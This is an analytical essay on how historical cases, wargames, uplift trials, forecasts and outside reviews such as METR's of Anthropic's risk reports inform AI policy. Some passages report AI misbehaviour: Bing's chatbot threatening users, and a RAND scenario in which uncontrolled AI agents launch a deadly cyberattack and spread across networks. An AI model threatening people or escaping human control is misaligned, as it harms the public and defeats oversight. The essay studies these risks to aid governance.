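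People with different aims have drawn different lessons from the failure of the Baruch Plan. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* presented the history as preparation for the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly on a dangerous technology. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, compares the plan with the partial success of SALT and argues that AI agreements should make it politically easier for countries to give up some sovereignty. Each lesson fits the facts of 1946, so we cannot tell from this case alone which is right.

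### What inspectors can check

In 1987, 41 years after Baruch's speech, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that let each inspect the other's missile sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how such inspections became acceptable and whether they could work for AI. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, a company that AI treaties would affect.

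Some methods reduce how much inspectors need to see. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. This lowers *a* in the inequality above.

Other treaties forbid most states to acquire nuclear weapons at all. Those states declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check these declarations on site. At first the agency concentrated on declared sites and missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Iraq came close to making a bomb while working in buildings next to ones the agency inspected. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed this, many states accepted agreements called Additional Protocols, which give inspectors more power to look for undeclared sites.

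Baker finds that the strongest verification system for each of three kinds of treaty (non-proliferation, arms limitation and test bans) has had no known major failure. This is limited evidence that the systems work, because few states have tested them. Iran is the only known case of a state pursuing a weapons programme under an Additional Protocol, and the International Atomic Energy Agency detected undeclared activity there. But a system that catches only half of violators would have a 50% chance of a perfect record after one attempt. The record also omits any programme that nobody discovered, though Baker notes that states that build a bomb usually have reasons to announce it.

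For AI, Baker considers only rules on training models with very large numbers of specialised chips. Inspectors would rely on mechanisms built into the chips, such as a log of the chip's activity that reveals tampering. Some nuclear experience applies and some doesn't:

| Task | Nuclear treaties | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Counting controlled items | States declare their nuclear material and inspectors measure it | Similar accounts could work for high-end chips |
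| Disclosing sensitive sites | Nearly all states disclose their nuclear energy facilities | States could disclose data centres |
| Finding secret activity | Inspectors detect particles that uranium enrichment scatters | No obvious counterpart |
| Checking how someone used an item | No precedent for software or computer hardware | Engineers would have to develop new methods |

AI has one advantage, which is that the supply chain for high-end chips is highly concentrated, while many countries have uranium.

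Baker is cautiously optimistic that, with enough preparation, no foreseeable obstacle would be worse than those states overcame in nuclear arms control. Engineers would first have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. States would also need to set up a limited inspection system early and design it so they could strengthen it later, since every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one.

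Much of the difficulty lies in the preparations, because secure chip checks are the part with no nuclear precedent. States also accepted nuclear inspections gradually over decades, and there may not be that much time for AI. If developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips, the rules would also have to cover smaller sites, which would be harder to find.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that nuclear verification works because experts can check physical measurements independently, and that no comparable method can detect an AI system's potential harms in advance. This is compatible with Baker's view, because an inspector might confirm that a company had used 10,000 chips for a month without learning whether the resulting model was dangerous. A treaty that limits computing power therefore seems more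 practical than one that limits what AI systems can do.

### Collecting cases instead of choosing one

A researcher who relies on a single historical case can choose one that suits their argument. AI Impacts, best known for its surveys of AI researchers, has tried to reduce this problem by collecting many cases.

In one collection of case studies, AI Impacts examined 37 trends, such as the longest bridge span and the power of explosives, to test whether technologies often improve in sudden jumps. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if the record bridge span had been rising by 2 metres a year and a new bridge beat it by 300 metres, the jump would be worth 150 years. Ten events, including the first atomic bombs and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, clearly produced a jump of more than 100 years in at least one trend.

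About a third of the trends contained such a jump. AI Impacts chose many of the trends because they seemed likely to contain one, so the share among all technologies is probably lower. The collection is good evidence that very large jumps happen, but it doesn't show how often to expect them in AI.

The other collection covers technologies that societies abandoned or held back despite strong incentives to develop them. Examples include geoengineering, which would deliberately alter the climate, and trials that infect volunteers to test vaccines. These cases count against the claim that nobody can stop a technology once it promises large rewards. They don't show how often restraint works, because the collection leaves out technologies that societies tried and failed to restrain. Restraint is also easier when a technology turns out to be less useful than its supporters expected, and it can be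 hard to judge how useful a technology would have been if nobody built it.

### Playing out an AI race

Unlike historical cases, games can include AI systems that don't exist yet. In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, two teams play governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling nearly 200 hours.

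In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort. It commits to both before learning what the other teams have done, and it can keep some of its choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. Research advances along a set path that ends in "radically transformative AI".

The facilitators identified twelve recurring patterns, including these:

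- Teams spied on one another and stole AI models or research secrets.
- Companies emphasised safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally.
- Companies usually sided with their home governments, and the bloc that was losing the race often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI.
- Governments made policy slowly and mostly in reaction to events.
- Companies and states usually cooperated only after governments intervened, for example by nationalising a company, and players often deceived one another even after agreeing to slow down.

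Games that ended well almost always involved coordination between rivals. Running the games also made the facilitators more worried about a war over AI, and more willing to accept China winning the race if an agreement protected the independence of other states.

The game can't be evidence that an AI race will occur, because its designers built in rivals competing for a technology that is possible under the rules. Companies' neglect of safety is more informative, since no rule required it, but players may have been acting out what they had read about AI races. In at least 25 of the 43 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

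Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three facilitators also helped design the game, judged its outcomes and wrote the paper. The facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the games. People remember dramatic endings better than dull ones, so wars may have been less common than the facilitators recall.

### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND's exercises are shorter and concern a single decision. Ten to 16 people spend two hours advising the US president on an AI crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the crisis takes a new turn halfway through. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations so far.

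*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same scenario. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, participants learn that AI agents that nobody controls launched the attack and are spreading through computer networks worldwide.

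Participants wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed. They would have treated an attack by China as an act of war and moved to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They saw that they could hardly do both, so a wrong guess about the attacker in the first week could have ruined their response a week later.

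They therefore looked for steps that would help whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might control. They also found that they lacked important tools, including:

- a way to shut down selected machines without shutting down everything
- experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly
- communications that a rogue AI could not compromise
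- a private channel to Beijing for discussing such an emergency

They could not agree on some points. Some wanted to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the government needed.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of a simulated crisis in which China launches a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months, and an American company then says it has achieved AGI and asks for government support. Participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage favoured aggressive action. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Sarma and colleagues point out that recommendations varied dramatically with how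 participants defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

A third scenario concerns biological threats. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists better disease surveillance and early warning among the capabilities that could improve preparedness.

Rich Girven, a RAND researcher, writes that the goal of the exercises "is not prediction but preparedness". They suit that goal well because participants notice gaps that are easy to overlook in a planning document, such as a missing phone line to Beijing when they need one within the hour. Officials can fix some of these gaps cheaply, however likely they think the scenario is.

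The results are still closer to a wish list than to a budget, because participants did not have to pay for what they requested and nobody measured how much each item would reduce the risk. The scenario also partly determined the answers, since people who don't know who attacked them will naturally ask for better ways to find out. Of the 50 participants in the four runs about rogue AI, 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations, and only seven were current or former senior officials like those all 50 were playing.

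Smith and colleagues plan to rerun the scenario with some of the missing tools available, such as rapid analysis of who launched the attack. If they assigned groups to the two versions at random, the exercise would become an experiment. If half of the groups without the tool recommended military action against China, compared with 20% of those with it, researchers would need about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This is feasible for an organisation that has already run hundreds of simulations. The results would be some of the first experimental evidence on how a government tool affects decisions in an AI crisis.

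### The objection that AI has no precedent

Sarma and colleagues consider historical analogies "of limited value" for forecasting artificial general intelligence, because nothing like it has existed. Yet they use one when they discuss how quickly AI might change the economy, comparing it to electricity, which took decades to make American factories more productive. They add that software can spread faster, and that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

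Researchers who use historical cases or games acknowledge the limits of their evidence. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that no episode offers a clean analogy, and use the Baruch Plan only to find mechanisms that might operate again. Baker limits the comparison to verification, where states face similar problems of guarding secrets and counting equipment, and lists the points at which it breaks down. RAND's researchers use games partly because the technology is hypothetical, and games let them explore a problem before anyone knows which factors matter.

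These replies are convincing when the aim is to find out what could happen. If distrust over inspections wrecked one agreement, negotiators should prepare for it in the next, even if AI is very different from uranium. The replies are weaker when someone argues that a treaty would succeed, because one important difference between the cases could make it fail.

Historical case studies and simulated crises don't provide the probability of an outcome. A base rate requires many comparable cases, including those where nothing happened, and there was only one Baruch Plan. Games can be repeated, but the results depend on the players and the rules. If a war broke out in 30 of 43 games, that would not mean the chance of a war over AI is 70%, and playing another thousand games would only give a more precise estimate of how such players behave under those rules.

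Sarma and colleagues recommend combining forecasts with scenario planning. They also want planners to decide in advance which events should make them revise their assumptions. One such event would be AI systems completing several-week software projects without help. They suggest that historians of technology and other specialists might question assumptions that AI forecasters share.

Institutes could combine these methods. After an exercise like RAND's, forecasters could estimate the chance that AI agents will escape human control and spread across networks within five years, and then the chance that a direct line to Beijing would change the outcome. The second estimate would still be a judgment, but about a specific measure that participants had needed and lacked during the exercise.

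## How the evidence reaches decisions, and how much should be required

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. He wrote that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Hardly anyone disputes that in principle, but people disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it acts and what it should do while it waits.

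### Rules that produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before passing any rules can keep that evidence from appearing. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and mostly choose what to publish. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes, so other developers could not learn from it. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and there is no data on a new kind of disaster until it happens.

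Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks or report incidents. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these would supply the missing information.

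One paper lists 15 process measures and compares how far seven jurisdictions had adopted them by February 2025. The European Union had fully adopted nine. The United States and the United Kingdom had each fully adopted one, by setting up a public institute that studies AI risks. None of the seven fully required companies to get an independent risk assessment.

Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, which held that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence but was vague about how to get that evidence. In July 2025 the same 17 people and three others made more specific proposals. They wanted governments to encourage outside testing before release, make large companies disclose more about their safety practices, collect reports of harm, and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. They also asked for evidence of marginal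 risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines. Uplift trials supply some of this evidence.

The two groups now agree on much of what governments should do first. Neither has said how much evidence would justify a substantive rule, such as a ban or a licensing scheme, though the standard of proof matters most for rules of this kind.

### The case for waiting

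A rule imposes burdens from the day it takes effect and may be hard to repeal even if it proves useless. In a field that changes this fast, waiting a year can bring much better information. Early rules can also target the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues accept that the computing power used to train a model can be a poor guide to its danger, though they defend using it as a trigger for process rules.

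Experts' fears can also be exaggerated. Forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices with AI would succeed in Active Site's laboratory trial. A government that had relied on their forecast in 2025 might have imposed costly safeguards against an effect that the trial could not detect. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, whom Casper and colleagues quote, object that there are no past data for calibrating the probability of an AI catastrophe. If a speculative probability were enough to justify an expensive rule, governments could justify one against almost anything.

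This case is strong for harms that build up gradually and can still be limited once a government sees them, such as AI-written spam. It is much weaker if the first clear evidence would be the disaster itself. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues note that this record led engineers to neglect warnings.

Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have used calls for more research to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". This is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence about AI, but it doesn't show that those people are wrong. Their main examples are tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, and in all four the warnings were right. A fair test would also include warnings that proved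 false and what was lost by acting on them.

They are also too quick to assume that the drawbacks of process rules are negligible. Disclosure can reveal commercial secrets, and a long report improves safety only if someone competent reads it and can act on it. The comparison of p × r × L with C also applies to process rules, although C is usually much smaller for them.

### When a trial is worth its price

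Better evidence helps a decision-maker only if it could change the decision. Economists call the benefit the value of information:

value of a trial = expected gain from deciding after it − expected gain from deciding now

Most of the numbers in this example come from the biological risk study. If AI has given novices a dangerous ability, experts put the yearly chance of a large epidemic at 1.25% without safeguards and 0.4% with them, a 68% reduction. If an epidemic costs $500 billion, the safeguards save $4.25 billion a year. If AI has not given novices this ability, we assume that the chance is 0.3% without safeguards and that they reduce it by the same 68%, which saves about $1 billion a year.

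Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely, and a perfect trial would reveal at once which is true. The costs of the safeguards in this table are invented:

| Yearly cost of safeguards | Best choice without a trial | Best choice after a trial | Yearly value of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | Adopt | Adopt whatever the result | Nothing |
| $2 billion | Adopt | Adopt only if AI gives the ability | $500 million |
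| $4 billion | Don't adopt | Adopt only if AI gives the ability | $125 million |
| $5 billion | Don't adopt | Don't adopt whatever the result | Nothing |

If the safeguards cost $2 billion, adopting them immediately gains $0.625 billion on average ((4.25 + 1)/2 − 2). Waiting for the result gains an average of $1.125 billion ((4.25 − 2)/2), because the government avoids paying for safeguards it doesn't need. The trial is worth the difference, $500 million, and Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. But if the safeguards cost less than $1 billion or more than $4.25 billion, no result could change the choice, so the trial would be worth nothing for this decision.

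Real trials can give the wrong answer. At a cost of $2 billion, the safeguards are worth adopting whenever the chance that AI gives novices the ability is above 31%. Suppose a small trial has a 36% chance of detecting the ability if it exists, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. If the trial finds nothing, the chance that the ability exists falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.64) / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 40%

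The government should still adopt the safeguards after a negative result from the small trial, so that trial is worth nothing here. A trial with a 90% chance of detecting the ability would be worth about $360 million, because a negative result would lower the chance that the ability exists to about 10%. Active Site's trial was too small to detect moderate effects reliably, but it would probably have detected one as large as the biological risk study assumed.

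The example also leaves out the months spent waiting for the result. If the government can easily lift the safeguards, it can adopt them immediately and drop them if a good trial finds nothing.

### Agreeing on a response in advance

People who disagree about whether or when a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if a test reveals it. Governments already use such if-then rules in fiscal and disaster policy.

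The example above can supply a trigger. Safeguards that cost $2 billion a year and remove 68% of the risk are worth adopting if the yearly chance of a $500 billion epidemic is above

2 / (0.68 × 500) = 0.59%

In a later survey about a slightly broader kind of outbreak, the median forecaster said the risk would be 0.7% if a laboratory trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% succeeded without it. A government could announce in advance that it will require the safeguards if a trial finds a difference that large. Someone who is sure that no trial will find this gives up little by agreeing. After the actual trial, the forecasters estimated the risk at 0.2%, well below the 0.7% associated with the trigger.

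Such a promise is much weaker if the party that made it can change it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing dangerous models, used to commit the company to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the 2026 version a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological or chemical weapons.

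A company can have good reasons to update a threshold, since early ones may turn out to measure the wrong thing. But when the company benefits from the change, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is an improvement or an excuse. Requiring an outside body's consent to changes would preserve some flexibility and make the company's promise more credible.

### Trials that take longer than a release

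AI companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. They launched four leading models while Active Site's trial was running. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's organisers, discussed this mismatch between the pace of trials and the pace of releases in a February 2026 post for METR.

Companies had less need of trials when AI did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, because a quick benchmark test could then help rule out danger. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Scores that high can't rule out danger, but Active Site's result shows that they also aren't enough to establish that a model is dangerous.

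Righetti proposes running trials perhaps twice a year, each with several models, while companies continue to test every new model on benchmarks. The trials would show what the benchmark scores mean in practice. Suppose 10% of novices succeed with a model that scores 50% on a benchmark, and 20% succeed with one that scores 70%. A company whose next model scores 75% would have some basis for estimating, before release, how many novices would succeed with it. The company would have much less basis for estimating this for a model that scores 95%, because no one would have observed novices using such a model.

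Six months between trials is a long time in this field, and results are also slow to appear. The organisers of Active Site's two-month trial published their results six months after it ended. If a similar trial began every six months, a model released just after one began would have to wait for the next, and its results would come out 14 months after its release. For periods when decision-makers need constant evidence, Righetti suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models appear.

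The proposal works only if companies can correct a mistake. If a trial finds that a model is more dangerous than expected, a company that runs it on its own servers can tighten the filters. But if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards, so a trial six months later would come too late. Righetti acknowledges this, and adds that the proposal also fails if the gap between trials is too long or the stakes in the meantime are too high. A company could offer a model only through its own servers at first and publish the weights after a trial, though the delay would put it at a disadvantage to competitors.

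Safeguards also take months to develop, so Righetti advises companies to build them before a trial shows they are necessary, and to decide early what result would make them switch the safeguards on. That way, a company doesn't have to choose between delaying a release and releasing without them.

### How companies have used test results

The clearest documented effects of this research are on companies' own decisions, such as Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the company's safeguards in a 2026 reply to a critic, which thezvi reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He says its biological safeguards are very strong because uplift trials produced worrying results and because the company has blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons.

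According to Amodei, these safeguards block enough legitimate requests that biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. He also says that Anthropic had models of its Mythos class in February 2026 but at first offered them only to selected partners for cyberdefence. It made them generally available in June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. He thinks Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by waiting.

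Amodei was defending his company, and thezvi thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act in several of the cases Amodei lists. Still, a company has little commercial reason to annoy biologists, so the account of the biological safeguards is fairly convincing. It does not show how much each piece of evidence mattered, because the trials and the blocked attempts both supported the safeguards, and Anthropic might have adopted them after either one.

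Adopting a safeguard also doesn't ensure that it works. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and retroactively raised its estimate of one category of chemical and biological risk as a result. An uplift trial can show that a company needs a filter, but the company then has to keep checking that the filter works.

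### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic argues in its risk reports, claim by claim, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the August report, it rated the risk from misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report in February.

METR reviewed this part of the August report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited rather than because they trusted Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

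Their doubt about the methods matters a great deal, because a reassuring report is strong evidence only if a dangerous model would probably have produced a different one. Suppose a reader starts with an 80% belief that the risk is low, and that the company's methods return the verdict "low" 95% of the time when this is true. If they also return it 70% of the time when the risk is high, the reader's confidence should rise only to

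(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 84%

If they wrongly returned it only 10% of the time, confidence should rise to 97%. These numbers are invented. METR's stated reason for agreeing will also weaken as the models improve, so a regulator shouldn't apply the October verdict to the next generation.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers' conclusions did not change during Anthropic's checks.

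METR had much more access for two documents it published on 5 November. One of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the danger that AI could speed up AI research so much that people can't keep it safe. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. If-then commitments are hard to enforce when well-informed experts can't tell whether the condition has been met.

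The other, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI's help. METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviewed staff. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, since publishing research secrets could increase the risk METR was assessing, but the redactions mean that readers have to take much of METR's judgment on trust.

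Outside review has some influence even without legal force. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version as the two had discussed. A better-argued report is useful to readers but doesn't by itself make a model safer.

### Whether forecasting changes decisions

It is much harder to trace a government decision about advanced AI to a particular survey, forecast or trial. Newsom's veto cited a lack of evidence rather than a study. California has since passed SB 53, which requires developers to assess catastrophic risks. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in that law, so companies' political support may have mattered as well as research. According to a comment in *Should forecasting receive more or less EA funding?*, British ministerial teams, senior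 US officials and safety teams at AI companies have used forecasting to inform decisions. But an official can find a forecast interesting without changing their decision because of it.

Effective altruists argued about this question in 2026, when *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* appeared on the movement's online forum. Its author had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction market, for about a year. The post estimates that the movement's funders have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and finds no clear case in which a forecast led to a better decision. By comparison, it credits one anti-malaria charity with saving about 200,000 lives. The author thinks forecasting survives because it is an enjoyable part of the community's culture, and that its supporters have a tool and are looking for a problem it can solve.

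The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that much of its influence is confidential. The institute says it has informed AI companies' policies on dangerous capabilities, advised senior US national security officials, and assisted research at American and British agencies. Its best public example is a funding decision by Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks, and the institute says this partly inspired Coefficient Giving to fund better benchmarks. The public announcement of the funding cites the tournament. The chief executive also conceded that forecasters had often underestimated AI progress, and that matching forecasts to decision-makers' needs remained difficult.

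The critic answered that people whose jobs depend on forecasting will tend to overestimate its usefulness. Others gave evidence that supports the critic. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* argues that even organisations that champion forecasting rarely change their own decisions because of it. The organiser of a yearly survey of AI forecasts, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, was unsure how much difference the survey had made and called the decision to run it again in 2026 borderline. But the organiser had spent only 18 hours setting it up, so it would not need to achieve much to be worthwhile.

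Supporters reply that the critic's standard would rule out most policy research, which is true because think tanks can seldom prove their influence either. The institute's comparison with think tanks is therefore fair, but it doesn't show that either kind of work is worth its cost. One commenter, who works on a forecasting platform for social scientists, suggested tracking what share of an organisation's spending is informed by forecasts and how much the forecasts change it. If forecasts inform 1% of a $10 billion budget and make that spending 5% more effective, they are worth $5 million a year.

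The critic is right that the public evidence is thin. Confidentiality explains some of this, but outsiders can't give the institute credit for effects they can't examine. An independent reviewer could read the confidential cases and publish an overall verdict, much as METR does with Anthropic's internal data. An easier test would be to ask officials to write down their choice before and after seeing a forecast. If almost nobody changed their mind, even accurate forecasts would add little to those decisions.

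### Who pays and who controls publication

Casper and colleagues warn that companies facing regulation have an interest in shaping the evidence. They point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry affiliations that it did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. The authors later added a general note that some had unlisted affiliations, and the 2025 proposals listed several of those affiliations. Readers of an article about regulation should know about such ties, though the ties don't make its argument wrong.

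Uplift trials depend more than surveys do on AI companies' cooperation or money. Righetti suggests that the companies could pool money for regular trials, or that government institutes could run them. A pool would make the researchers less dependent on any one company, but the companies would still share an interest in reassuring results, so someone else should choose the tasks and have the right to publish.

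METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, Scripps News reports, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could withdraw both. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes an arrangement announced in October 2026 that gives METR more freedom. Six METR employees have office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, and they can publish without prior approval.

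The conditions differ considerably from one project to another:

| Project | What the company or funder provided | What control it had |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact the review, but removed nothing |
| METR's November assessment | Internal data and interviews | Could redact, and removed most of the key evidence |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Offices, equipment and access | Can make limited redactions |
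| Delphi study of 272 experts | Money from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia | Reviewed the design |

Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence how they collected, analysed, interpreted or reported the Delphi data. Their core team declares no competing interests, and the data are public, so critics can repeat the analysis, though not the design stage. The design matters because the scale and the definition of a catastrophe probably affected the answers. However, a bank's preferred result is not obvious, because its industry is among those the panel considered most exposed to AI risks but also stands to gain from using AI.

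Money from philanthropists who worry about AI can create bias too. The Forecasting Research Institute has received tens of millions of dollars in grants and has done commissioned research to guide Coefficient Giving's grantmaking. A funder that uses the results has reason to want them to be accurate, but it also chooses which questions the institute studies. Researchers who depend on one funder may avoid questions whose answers could make their work seem less important.

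The field is also so small that some people fill several roles. Righetti helped run Active Site's trial, co-wrote the study of how well forecasters predicted its result, advises the Forecasting Research Institute and has written for METR. This experience is valuable, and the trial's main result went against what most experts expected. But when a trial, a forecast and a policy proposal agree, a government should check whether the same few people worked on all three.
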